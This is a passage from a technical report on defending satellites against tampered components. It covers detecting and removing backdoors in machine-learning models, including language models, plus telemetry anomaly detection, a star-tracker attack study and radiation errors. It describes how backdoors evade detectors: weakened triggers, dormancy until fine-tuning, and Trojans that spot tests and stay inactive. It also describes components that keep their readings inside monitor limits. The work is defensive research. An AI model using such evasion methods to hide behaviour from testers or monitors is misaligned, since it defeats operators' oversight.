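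Backdoors were significantly easier to find in models that NIST had fine-tuned from a known source model, because a detector could subtract the source's weights and examine only what had changed. A satellite team that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model could therefore supply the starting model and keep a copy for comparison. This won't help if the starting model already has a backdoor.

### Newer detectors and attacks that evade them

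*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) changes the quantity that a detector minimises during its search, so that ordinary features of a class interfere less with the signs of a backdoor. This change can be added to many detectors without altering how they otherwise work. When testing a cloud-detection model, the hope is that the search would no longer settle on a plain white patch.

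Language models, which have also flown on satellites, need a different approach because there are too many possible triggers to search. BAIT, one of the TrojAI detectors, tries to recover both the trigger and the attacker's chosen response. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for five older search methods that BAIT's developers adapted for comparison.

Most detectors look for signs of a strong backdoor, so attackers can evade them by making the backdoor weaker. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes extra training that weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. The trigger then works less often, and none of the input changes found by *Neural Cleanse* is abnormally small anymore.

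TrojAI's testers ran a similar test on models that NIST had rejected because their backdoors didn't work often enough. On models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. On language models, four detectors that had scored perfectly did worse on the weaker backdoors, and the worst did no better than guessing.

How much a trigger's reliability matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a trigger works 40% of the time, the chance of hiding a ship on three passes in a row is only about 6%. But an attacker who needs just one wrong answer during a five-year mission could succeed with a weak backdoor.

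Tests can also miss a backdoor because it is not yet active. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one in a pretrained image model that stays dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model for a particular job. The attacker doesn't need the customer's training data, only a rough idea of the job and some similar images from a public source. The team should therefore test the model both when it is downloaded and after fine-tuning. Rounding the weights can also activate a backdoor, so it makes sense to test the rounded model too.

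### Comparing the original with the version on the accelerator

The tests so far examine a model file, but the spacecraft runs a rounded and compiled version of the model on an accelerator. The natural check is to give both versions the same images and compare their outputs.

It's best to make this comparison in two stages, so that harmless rounding differences don't mask malicious ones. The team can simulate the rounded model on an ordinary computer and first compare the simulation with the original. Some differences are expected here, and the team can look into the large ones. It then compares the simulation with the accelerator. Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so if the manufacturer documents its rounding rules, the two outputs should match to the last digit, and any mismatch needs an explanation.

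The team should compare the scores for every class, and the outputs of intermediate layers if the accelerator makes them available, because the final labels can match even when these values have changed. The team should also run thousands of images in a row without a restart, to expose Trojans that activate after a certain number of images.

If 3,000 images produce no mismatch, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar images would. A Trojan activated by a special pattern won't cause a mismatch on images without that pattern, so the test images should include some with added patches, marks in the corners and any triggers that the reconstruction search has found. If the original model already has a backdoor, both versions will give the same wrong answer, so this comparison can't replace the earlier tests.

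### Known answers in orbit

The same idea works after launch. The satellite carries a fixed set of test images, and the operator knows the exact output the model should produce for each. Every week, or after any update, the satellite runs the model on these images and reports the scores. This would reveal a swapped or damaged model file, or a fault in the accelerator that affects ordinary images. If the test covers the whole chain, including the brightness correction and the decision to delete, it would also reveal the lowered deletion threshold described earlier.

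Testing the model on a set of images won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the images contains the trigger. The operator can make detection more likely by including clear pictures of places someone might want to hide, such as harbours and airfields.

A fixed set of test images is also weak because a malicious flight computer could store the correct answers and send those, or a Trojan could detect the test and stay inactive until it ends. The operator can make both harder by sending up new images and mixing them with real ones. Ten images of 50 kilobytes each would take 40 seconds to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link, which is practical on some passes.

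An even simpler check for the cloud detector is to have the satellite send down a thumbnail of every picture it deletes. Fifty thumbnails of 5 kilobytes each would take two seconds of a 1-megabit-per-second downlink, and a person could see at once that a picture logged as 88% cloud shows a clear harbour. The thumbnails have to come from a part of the system that the attacker doesn't control, such as the camera's own processor.

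### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test that runs in a feasible time can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The paper has two such results, which differ in what the tester can see.

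One result concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker takes any model and adds a check for a digital signature. In an image, for example, some barely visible details encode a message and others encode its signature. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and behaves normally otherwise. To see any difference, the tester would have to forge a valid signature. This result applies to every kind of model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. But a tester who has the model file may well notice the added check. Reese and colleagues consider unusual structures relatively easy to find, because most models follow published designs.

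The other result is more surprising, because the backdoor should stay hidden even from a tester who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random features learning, in which the early weights are random numbers that never change and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. They look ordinary, but along one secret direction they fall into thin, regular bands. A small change to an image along that direction alters the model's answer. Finding the bands without knowing the direction would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

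The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. That conclusion is broader than the second proof, which rules out a general test that is certain to find every backdoor in every kind of model. The proof doesn't cover the networks that satellites normally use, in which training changes every layer, and it doesn't show that attackers use such backdoors. For random-feature models, the buyer can guard against the backdoor by generating the random numbers itself and checking that the trainer used them.

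Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, and needs 1,000 examples to teach it a secret rule for recognising triggers. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers equally well. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

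This is of limited use before launch, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and normally has none. Kaneko also notes that the proof is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't cover detecting or removing a backdoor. The proof does suggest who poses a risk, since a contractor who chooses the weights or the random numbers might be able to plant a cryptographic backdoor, but someone who only supplies falsely labelled images can't.

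### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a team can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, it can still try to make any backdoor useless. As a toy example, suppose a program is meant to multiply by 3, but someone has altered it to give a wrong answer for one secret number, 17. A user who wants 3 × 17 can pick a random number, say 5, and run the program on 22 (17 + 5) and on 5. The program returns 66 and 15, and subtracting gives the correct answer, 51. The program never received 17, so the user avoided the backdoor without knowing that 17 was the trigger.

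The trick works because multiplication has a known structure, which lets the user work out the answer to one question from the answers to two random ones. Cloud pictures have no such formula, so for image models people have to rely on methods that usually weaken a backdoor but come with no comparable guarantee.

Most of these involve further training on the ground. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images is the simplest, but it left the backdoor working at least 93% of the time in four of Wang and colleagues' six models. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because they may serve the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) found that neither pruning nor fine-tuning was enough by itself and combined the two. A TrojAI team developed a more drastic method called SEAM, which trains the model on random labels until it can no longer do its original task and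 the backdoor stops working, then retrains it on that task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

Removing a backdoor works better if the team has found its trigger first. Wang and colleagues added their reconstructed triggers to some training images, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained the models. This reduced the backdoors' success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models and lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

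TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. It scored each method by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it removed by the share of normal accuracy it kept. The best method for image models scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). For language models, the best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, hardly better than the 0.45 of NIST's sample program. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

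Further training on the ground adds no work for the satellite, and pruning may make the model slightly faster. Both methods reduce accuracy somewhat, and the team has to test the model again because it has changed. Methods that run in orbit, however, use some of the satellite's limited power.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the cloud detector takes 5 seconds per image on an accelerator that draws 10 watts. A hundred images a day then take about 8 minutes and 1.4 watt-hours. One defence adds random noise to an image many times and uses the most common answer, which makes a small trigger less likely to work. With 100 noisy copies of each image, this would take almost 14 hours and 139 watt-hours a day, or 29% of the energy available to a satellite that generates 20 watts on average. Blurring each image once would take almost no extra time or energy, but it could also blur small ships,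 and it wouldn't help if the trigger is the harbour itself.

A less demanding defence for this satellite is to carry a second cloud detector from a different supplier and delete an image only if both models classify it as cloudy. By the same figures, this would use an extra 1.4 watt-hours a day, and the satellite would send down some extra cloudy images. An attacker would then need a backdoor in both models. The two suppliers shouldn't start from the same pretrained network, because a single backdoor in that network could end up in both models.

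## Detecting a malicious component from its behaviour in orbit

A malicious component that passes every test before launch still has to act eventually, and the operator may be able to notice when it does. A star tracker might report a direction that doesn't fit the satellite's motion, or a program might send a command it has never sent before. Operators can look for such behaviour with tools ranging from simple alarms to AI models. These tools detect unusual behaviour in general, so somebody still has to work out whether tampering caused it.

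### Fixed limits

The simplest method is to set a minimum and maximum for each measurement and raise an alarm when a reading falls outside that range. For example, a battery's temperature limits might be 0 and 40 °C. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) write in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* that spacecraft engineers typically have these alarms and others that recognise known fault patterns, but usually find subtler problems by hand.

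Tighter limits catch more problems but also cause more false alarms. Suppose software checks a reading once a second and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. At 86,400 checks a day, that reading will cause about 0.86 false alarms a day, and a satellite with 100 such readings will have about 86. If an engineer needs half an hour to investigate each one, they will take 43 hours of work a day.

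Requiring two bad readings in a row before raising an alarm would cut false alarms from 0.86 a day to about one in 300 years if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because a disturbance such as sunlight in a star tracker's lens tends to last several seconds. Waiting for the second reading also gives a real problem more time to do damage.

Fixed limits work well for detecting a component that fails badly. They are much less useful against a malicious one, because its designer can often look up or guess the limits and keep the component's readings inside them.

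### Comparing redundant sensors

Many satellites carry several sensors that measure the same thing. If one starts giving false readings, the others will contradict it, but this helps only if the software combines the readings sensibly.

Suppose three star trackers measure the same angle and report 10.0°, 10.1° and 40.0°. The average, 20.0°, is about 10° wrong, but the median, 10.1°, is still accurate. Averaging works well for untampered trackers because it reduces random noise, but it gives a malicious tracker a third of the weight. A full orientation involves three angles, so real software needs a slightly more complicated rule than a median, such as ignoring any tracker that disagrees with the other two. With only two trackers, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which tracker is wrong.

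### The MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiment

The best public test of limits and redundancy against a malicious component is the star tracker study by McAmis and colleagues, presented in February 2026. They ran NASA's cFS flight software on an ordinary computer and connected it to a simulation of a satellite in low orbit. In each test, the satellite received a command to turn to a new orientation, which it normally reached within 30 seconds. The attack began partway through the turn, and the test ended after 120 seconds if the satellite hadn't reached its target.

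Each tracker reported the orientation once a second as a quaternion, a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. The Limit Checker, an optional cFS application, checked that each number was within this range and had changed by neither too much nor too little since the previous second. After a set number of failed checks in a row, it switched the tracker off.

The researchers first tuned these limits on uncompromised trackers. When the Limit Checker acted after only two failures, a maximum change of 0.01 was too strict, and the checker switched them off in the middle of the turn. Using three trackers didn't help, because all three measured the same motion and exceeded the same limit. Making the checker wait for six failures solved the problem.

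They then tried two attacks.

In the data attack, the malicious tracker changed each of its four numbers by the midpoint between the smallest and largest permitted change. With limits of 0.001 and 0.1, for example, each number moved by 0.0505 every second, rising to 1 and then falling towards −1. These readings were unrelated to the satellite's real orientation but always stayed within the limits.

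In the timing attack, the tracker's readings were correct, but it held them back for a few seconds and then sent them all at once.

The table gives the cumulative pointing error in radian-seconds. This is the angle between the satellite's actual and intended orientations, added up over time. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Situation | One tracker | Three trackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trackers honest, suitable limits | 5.1 | 5.1 |
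| All trackers honest, limits too strict | 118–169 | 118–169 |
| Data attack by one tracker | 161–230 | 74–157 |
| Timing attack, two readings at a time, no alarm | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Timing attack, two readings at a time, alarm switches the tracker off | 192 | 5.2 |

Every turn under the data attack failed, even with two uncompromised trackers. A total error of 74 over two minutes averages about 35°, which is far too large for pointing a camera or a directional antenna. In the worst case, with one tracker, the average was about 110°.

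Stricter limits didn't reliably reduce the error. With three trackers, the error was about 74 when the largest permitted change was 0.01, but about 157 when the limit was 0.0001. The paper doesn't explain this, but the uncompromised trackers may have broken the stricter limit by correctly reporting that the satellite was swinging around, and been switched off as a result.

The timing attack was much weaker. With three trackers, it lengthened the turn by about 3.4%, which McAmis and colleagues say could sometimes be catastrophic. That seems unlikely for most satellites, since 3.4% of a 30-second turn is about one second, or a single step of the simulation. The attack was more serious with one tracker, where sending three readings at a time raised the error to 39 without setting off an alarm.

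### Would a better comparison have caught it?

McAmis and colleagues conclude that satellite designers must either add countermeasures that make the satellite perform worse in normal use or leave it unable to survive a malicious component. Their results support this for the Limit Checker rules they tested, but not for redundancy in general.

McAmis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the trackers in pairs would catch this data attack, because the malicious tracker would differ greatly from the other two, which would agree with each other. But they give several reasons for not relying on this check. It works only if just one of the three trackers is malicious. Many satellites combine different kinds of sensor, such as a star tracker and a Sun sensor, which are harder to compare directly. The researchers who proposed the check also warned that it may fail against a stealthy attack. More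 generally, McAmis and colleagues think that adding a new fixed rule for every attack doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can always stay just inside the new rule.

The last objection is correct, but a good rule limits how much harm an attacker can do without breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest trackers agree to within 0.01° and the software ignores any tracker that is more than 0.05° from the others. An attacker can then falsify a reading by up to 0.05°. If the software averages the three trackers, the result moves by up to about 0.017°, which shifts the camera's view by about 150 metres on the ground from an altitude of 500 kilometres. This might spoil some precise measurements, but it won't make the satellite tumble.

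Checking that the squares of the quaternion's four numbers add up to 1, as they must for a valid orientation, is even simpler and might have exposed the attack. The paper describes the attack as changing each number separately, which would usually break this rule, unless the simulation rescaled the numbers and the paper didn't mention it. A more careful attacker would send valid orientations, so this check is worth having but isn't enough.

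McAmis and colleagues also object that the Limit Checker is poorly suited to the task. They had to write their own functions to compare successive readings and measure timing. Their rules for the star trackers used 51 of the 176 available slots (29%) before they had added any for the batteries or temperatures. However, 176 is only the default size, and the software that combines the readings could do pairwise comparisons without using any slots.

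### Devices from different vendors

As with flight computers that vote, comparing trackers won't help if all of them contain the same malicious firmware. The obvious remedy is to buy them from different vendors.

Suppose each vendor independently has a 1% chance of supplying malicious trackers. If all three trackers come from one vendor, there is a 1% chance that all three are malicious. If they come from three vendors, the chance that at least two are malicious falls to about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one is malicious rises to about 3%. Using several vendors therefore makes the satellite safer only if its software can cope with one malicious tracker. McAmis and colleagues similarly call vendor diversity important but insufficient, because their attacks needed only one malicious component.

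Three trackers need to come from three vendors, because a vendor that supplied two of them could outvote the third. The vendors may also share an image sensor supplier or a piece of open-source code, which would make their trackers less independent than they look. Using different models is also expensive for small missions, as each needs its own driver, mounting and tests. A cheaper option is to check one good star tracker against other kinds of sensor already on the satellite.

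### Comparing measurements with a physical model

Different sensors can check one another because they all have to obey the same physics. If a gyroscope measures a turn of 0.5° per second, the star tracker's orientation should change by 0.5° every second. The software can use this to predict the tracker's next reading and calculate the residual:

r(t) = measurement at time t − prediction for time t

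An uncompromised tracker's residuals will be small and vary randomly around zero. In the data attack described above, the reported orientation changed by several degrees per second independently of the satellite's motion, so the residuals would have been very large.

A smaller false reading is harder to detect because it may be no larger than an occasional honest error. But it persists, and a cumulative-sum test takes advantage of this. The test keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero:

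S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

Here |r(t)| is the size of the residual, and b is an allowance slightly larger than a typical residual without tampering. S grows when |r(t)| is larger than b and shrinks when it is smaller, but never falls below zero. The software raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

For example, suppose an untampered tracker's residuals are about 0.01°, b is 0.02° and the threshold is 0.1°. A single bad reading with a residual of 0.08° raises S from zero to 0.06°, and S returns to zero six seconds later. A malicious tracker that keeps the residual at 0.03° raises S by 0.01° every second, so S passes the threshold after 11 seconds. A fixed limit of 0.05° on each residual would raise an alarm for the harmless error and miss the persistent one.

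The same test would help against the timing attack. McAmis and colleagues found that the Limit Checker can't count repeated bursts, because it resets its count after every message that arrives normally. A cumulative sum falls only gradually when messages arrive normally. If the software expects one reading a second but alternately receives none and two, the residual has a size of 1 every second. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the alarm comes after 11 seconds. A single accidental delay raises the total to only 1, and it returns to zero two seconds later.

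An attacker who knows b can keep every residual just below it. The harm this allows depends on how accurate the prediction is. Gyroscopes drift, and a satellite normally uses its star tracker to correct them. Suppose a cheap gyroscope can drift by 5° an hour. A malicious star tracker could then shift its own readings by 4° an hour, and the software would treat the difference as gyroscope drift and "correct" for it. After an hour, the camera would be pointing about 35 kilometres away from its target.

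The operator can catch this with a measurement that doesn't drift. The coastal satellite's pictures provide an unusually good one, because the operator can compare the coastlines in them with a map. If a picture is 35 kilometres from where it should be, the error will be obvious. Solar panels can also provide a rough check, since panels turned 60° away from the Sun receive only half as much light.

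Physical models work for other devices too, such as reaction wheels, whose speed determines how far the satellite should turn. A malicious wheel could report a false speed, but it would also need control of the star tracker and gyroscope to hide the satellite's real motion. The calculations are simple enough for almost any flight computer. The main difficulty is that these models can't predict what many components should do, such as how often a radio should transmit or which images an AI model should delete.

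### Learning what normal telemetry looks like

When engineers can't write down a model, a program can learn one from past telemetry. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) reports its best results from a neural network that predicts the next readings from recent ones and flags readings that differ too much from the prediction. This is a residual test with a learned prediction. Another common approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to do this well for normal telemetry, so a poor reconstruction suggests something unusual has happened.

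The main public test of such detectors is ESA's benchmark, which Kotowski and colleagues created with spacecraft engineers. It contains about 1.55 billion data points from two anonymised missions, with 76 telemetry channels in Mission 1 and 100 in Mission 2. Engineers and machine-learning experts labelled 844 events, but fewer than 150 are anomalies. Almost all the others are rare but normal events, such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations.

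The main score, F0.5, combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of events that the detector finds):

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The F0.5 score gives more weight to precision than to recall because false alarms waste engineers' time. A detector can therefore score well while missing many events. With a precision of 1, it scores 0.83 even if it finds only half of them.

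Several newer studies have used the benchmark. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs no labelled examples and retrains every month.

| Detector | Mission and channels | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
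| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kotowski and colleagues, best baseline | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Goetze and colleagues, full size | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.998 | 0.723 | 0.927 |
| Goetze and colleagues, reduced for onboard use | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.888 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, best method | Mission 1, all channels | 0.832 | 0.627 | 0.781 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 1, all channels | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.700 |
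| Nguyen and colleagues, best method | Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.779 | 0.530 | 0.712 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 2, all channels | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.698 |

Detectors have improved quickly. According to Alcarria and colleagues, the best of the original baselines scored only 0.061 on all the channels of Mission 1 and 0.241 on all those of Mission 2. But the best detector in the table still misses more than a quarter of the events.

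The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the studies divided the data differently. Nguyen and colleagues also report accuracies for their best methods that are too high to be consistent with their formula for scoring whole events, so they may have scored individual data points instead. In Mission 2, the detector by Alcarria and colleagues wrongly flagged about 20% of normal data points, which is not clear from the precision figure alone.

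The scores for Mission 2 are also a poor measure of how well methods detect real anomalies, since 613 of its 644 events were normal. One simple method scored 0.949 on a subset of its channels, mostly by detecting large, sudden changes that were normal. Kotowski and colleagues report that none of their baselines could accurately identify the nine real anomalies in the test data. Entrants in an ESA competition based on Mission 1 likewise didn't have to separate anomalies from rare normal events. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that came third in the final ranking, with a score of 0.853.

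A smaller dataset comes from OPS-SAT, a shoebox-sized ESA satellite that operated from 2019 to 2024. *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) tests 30 detectors on 2,123 short pieces of telemetry from nine channels. The best detector trained on labelled faults scored 0.946 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and the best one without labels scored 0.726.

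A larger share of alarms would be false in daily use, because engineers chose these pieces for being interesting and about 20% contain an anomaly. The best detector found 93% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged about 1% of the normal pieces. At those rates, if only one piece in 1,000 were anomalous, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

The alarm threshold matters as much as the choice of network. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes an autoencoder that separates normal from anomalous examples almost perfectly, with a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.001. At one check a second, a rate of 0.001 would mean about 86 false alarms a day. Alcarria and colleagues reset their threshold every month by fitting a curve to the highest 2% of anomaly scores and estimating the level that about 1% would exceed. They then merge alarms less than six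 hours apart, so engineers see one event instead of dozens.

Limited computing resources are becoming less of an obstacle. The reduced detector by Goetze and colleagues needs only 59 kilobytes of working memory, or 0.36% of what they consider typical for a CubeSat. This weakens the argument in *Silent Subversion* that small satellites lack the resources for continuous anomaly detection, although the memory figure is a software estimate and the detector hasn't flown.

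### Why finding faults doesn't prove a detector can find deception

None of these studies tested detectors on false telemetry from a malicious component, so it is unknown whether a detector that finds 72% of faults would find a similar share of attacks, or any at all.

An attacker who controls a sensor can choose readings that look normal, whereas a broken sensor's readings depend on its fault. A malicious star tracker could, for example, replay genuine readings from a similar orbit the week before. Detectors that learn from labelled faults are particularly vulnerable to this. Part of Allegrini and Pompei's method compares telemetry with the shapes of known anomalies, and there is no reason to expect deliberately falsified readings to match them.

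Monthly retraining also gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the detector. A malicious component could change its readings so slowly that each month's training data makes the latest change look normal. Alcarria and colleagues remove extreme values before training, but a slow change may not produce any.

A low sampling rate can also hide attacks. In their studies of Mission 1, Nguyen, Alcarria and their colleagues convert the telemetry to one value every 30 seconds. That would hide a timing attack that delays readings by a second or two, and a two-minute data attack would cover only about four samples.

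Some attacks don't appear in the telemetry. In a 2023 exercise, researchers from the French company Thales put malicious code on the OPS-SAT satellite. Force India's *Thales Seizes Control of ESA Demonstration Satellite in the First Cybersecurity Exercise* reports that they altered images from its camera and hid selected areas while concealing their activity. The nine channels in the OPS-SAT dataset come from magnetic and light sensors, which would have given the same readings whether or not someone had altered an image.

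Learned detectors could still be useful against deception if they check many channels for consistency. An attacker who controls only the star tracker can't change the reported solar power, temperatures or radio signal strength. The best method that Nguyen and colleagues tried on Mission 1, which learns how channels are related, scored only 0.055 with six channels but 0.781 with all of them. That result is about faults, but it suggests that the extra channels contain useful evidence. A proper test would let the attacker study the detector before adding false readings to real telemetry, and would report how far the satellite could go wrong before an alarm.

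### Monitoring messages and software

Telemetry mostly describes the satellite's physical condition, so monitoring a program's messages, processor use and files is often a better way to find out if it is malicious. Testers can do this before launch. In orbit, a monitoring program has to select the relevant data and raise an alarm by itself, which is called intrusion detection.

The easiest detection rules follow from each component's job. A health monitor never needs to switch off a star tracker, so one such command is enough to raise an alarm. Other rules compare activity with its normal level, such as one message a second from the tracker. An attack can also consist of several steps that each look ordinary, so the detection system has to keep a record of earlier events as well as check each message. *Beyond Obscurity*, a paper on CubeSat security, concentrates on such multi-stage attacks.

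The monitor, like the recorders used in testing, should run outside cFS because Vanlyssel and colleagues found no isolation between cFS applications. A separate processor that reads the traffic on the cables between the flight computer and its peripherals would be a good place for it.

Such a monitor would probably have caught SOLO, the component that switched off a star tracker and took its place. SOLO's false messages stayed inside the flight computer, so the cable from the real tracker would have carried no messages while telemetry showed the tracker working normally. But a monitor that only counts messages wouldn't catch the data attack by McAmis and colleagues, because the malicious tracker sent one correctly formatted message a second, as expected. The satellite needs both message monitoring and a physical model because they catch different attacks.

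In October 2025, *SpyChain* stated that no publicly known operational satellite had intrusion detection. This may already have been slightly out of date. According to an article by the satellite company Kratos, the consulting firm Deloitte is running a system called Silent Shield on its own satellite, Deloitte-1. The system is separate from the components it monitors, and it sends data to the ground to train AI models. Another company, Proof Labs, trains its detector by simulating attacks on a digital copy of a satellite called Moonlighter. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either system.

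The same article mentions an academic experiment that its operators had to stop almost immediately because the detection tool filled the spacecraft's storage with logs. A monitor that saves 200 bytes about each of 500 messages a second would produce 8.6 gigabytes a day, more than the 8-gigabyte memory card on OPS-SAT could hold. Recording one 4-byte count per minute for each of 50 message types would take less than 0.3 megabytes a day. The monitor could then save full details only for the minutes around an alarm.

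Designers also have to decide what the satellite should do after an alarm. Deloitte wants satellites to take approved defensive measures without waiting for the ground, which could help when no ground station is in view. But the Kratos article warns that a false alarm that triggers a defence could do more harm than an attack. In the star tracker experiment, for example, wrongly switching off uncompromised trackers raised the pointing error from about 5 to between 118 and 169. An attacker might also cause false alarms to make the satellite disable its own equipment. A milder response is to stop using a suspect tracker's readings but leave it on and record its output, so that the software can start using it again if the alarm was false.

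### CyberCUBE

ESA now has a satellite for testing these ideas in orbit. A Falcon 9 rocket launched CyberCUBE on 7 July 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romanian firm leads ESA cybersecurity satellite mission launched on SpaceX Falcon 9*). The CubeSat is the same size as OPS-SAT, and ESA expects to operate it for at least a year.

ESA's *CyberCUBE* (2026), a technical note for researchers, describes a service that monitors processor use, memory use and the CAN bus, a shared cable over which the satellite's units exchange messages. The service runs in the payload, which is physically separate from the flight computer and has its own radio link, so researchers should be able to run risky experiments without losing control of the satellite. They can first try each experiment on a full copy of the satellite that ESA has on the ground.

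ESA's *Call for Ideas* invited proposals for experiments on topics including intrusion detection and AI-based anomaly detection, with applicants to be notified by 31 July. ESA had received CyberCUBE's first signal by mid-July, according to WebWire's *CyberCUBE, ESA’s mission to strengthen the cybersecurity of space systems, successfully launched*. Experiments could begin about a month after launch, but no results from orbit appear to be public as of early December 2026.

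The most useful experiment would be a blind trial like the one suggested for integration tests, using a harmless stand-in for a malicious component. It could also measure how long detection takes. Repeating it on the ground copy would show how strongly radiation, temperature changes and gaps in radio contact affect the results. CyberCUBE's monitoring service may be well suited to detecting a unit that falls silent or sends too many messages. The technical note doesn't mention any monitoring of messages between applications inside the flight computer, where most of the activity in both SpyChain and SOLO took place.

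## Telling tampering from radiation, defects and accidents

Nearly all anomalies that operators detect in orbit have innocent causes, so tampering can still be very unlikely even when the evidence fits it well.

### How far evidence should move an investigator

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine new evidence with what was already known. Its odds form is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

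The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if someone tampered, divided by the chance of seeing it if nobody did. In an invented example, one anomaly in 10,000 is due to tampering, and investigators find evidence that is 100 times as likely if someone tampered. This evidence multiplies the odds of tampering by 100, from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999, which is a probability of only about 1%. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 50%.

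The starting odds matter just as much. If investigators already knew that someone had altered other parts from the same vendor, they might start with a one in 100 chance of tampering, and the first piece of evidence alone would raise it to 50%.

Comparing tampering with only one alternative can easily mislead investigators. Suppose that of the 10,000 anomalies, radiation causes 4,999, defects cause 5,000 and tampering causes one. Evidence that rules out radiation eliminates about half the cases, but it raises the probability of tampering only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,001, because defects account for all the other remaining cases.

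### How often radiation flips bits

A charged particle that passes through a memory chip leaves a trail of electric charge, and the resulting pulse of current can flip a stored bit. In low-orbit satellites, many of these flips happen in the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where the Earth's magnetic field is weak and the inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground.

*A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per bit per day for commercial memory chips on the ocean-monitoring satellite Jason-2. At that rate, a 40-megabyte program would have about 150 bit flips a day.

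The solar observatory SOHO, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, has a similar rate. *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO* (Curdt and Fleck, 2015) reports between 0.5 and 1.3 bit flips a minute in the spacecraft's 2-gigabit data recorder under normal conditions, and a peak of 80 a minute during a solar storm in July 2000.

Radiation also causes errors in newer hardware. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a test in which Google's researchers fired protons at one of the company's AI processors. Its memory had one uncorrectable error for about every 44 rad of radiation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives an expected dose of about 150 rad a year for a well-shielded processor in low orbit, which would mean three or four such errors per chip each year.

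### Correcting the errors

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. In a small Hamming code, three check bits protect four data bits, and the seven bits are numbered 1 to 7. Check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each check passes if the bits it covers include an even number of ones. If checks 1 and 4 fail and check 2 passes, the flipped bit is bit 5 (1 + 4), so the memory flips it back.

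This code fails if two bits in the same word flip. A common version adds one more check bit, which lets it correct one error and detect two. Wang, Qiu and colleagues note that protecting each byte separately in this way takes five extra bits, or 62.5% more memory. Protecting 64 bits together takes only eight extra bits.

In scrubbing, the memory controller reads every word in turn and corrects single-bit errors before a second particle is likely to flip another bit in the same word. SOHO takes 29 minutes to scrub its whole recorder. At one flip a minute, two independent flips should land in the same word about once in 18 years. Without scrubbing, about a thousand words would have two wrong bits after a year.

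One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells. SOHO's designers put each bit of a word on a different chip, so that a single strike normally damages only one bit per word. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) assumes in its simulations of AI models that a third of strikes flip more than one bit.

Triple redundancy, which runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority result, protects calculations as well as stored data. Ma and Bloom say that it takes more than three times the area and power, and that the commercial memory in small satellites often has no error correction at all. Their method repairs an AI model in software by estimating damaged weights from undamaged ones. It typically about doubled how long a model could run without a reload before its errors grew by 5%.

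### Random flips and chosen flips

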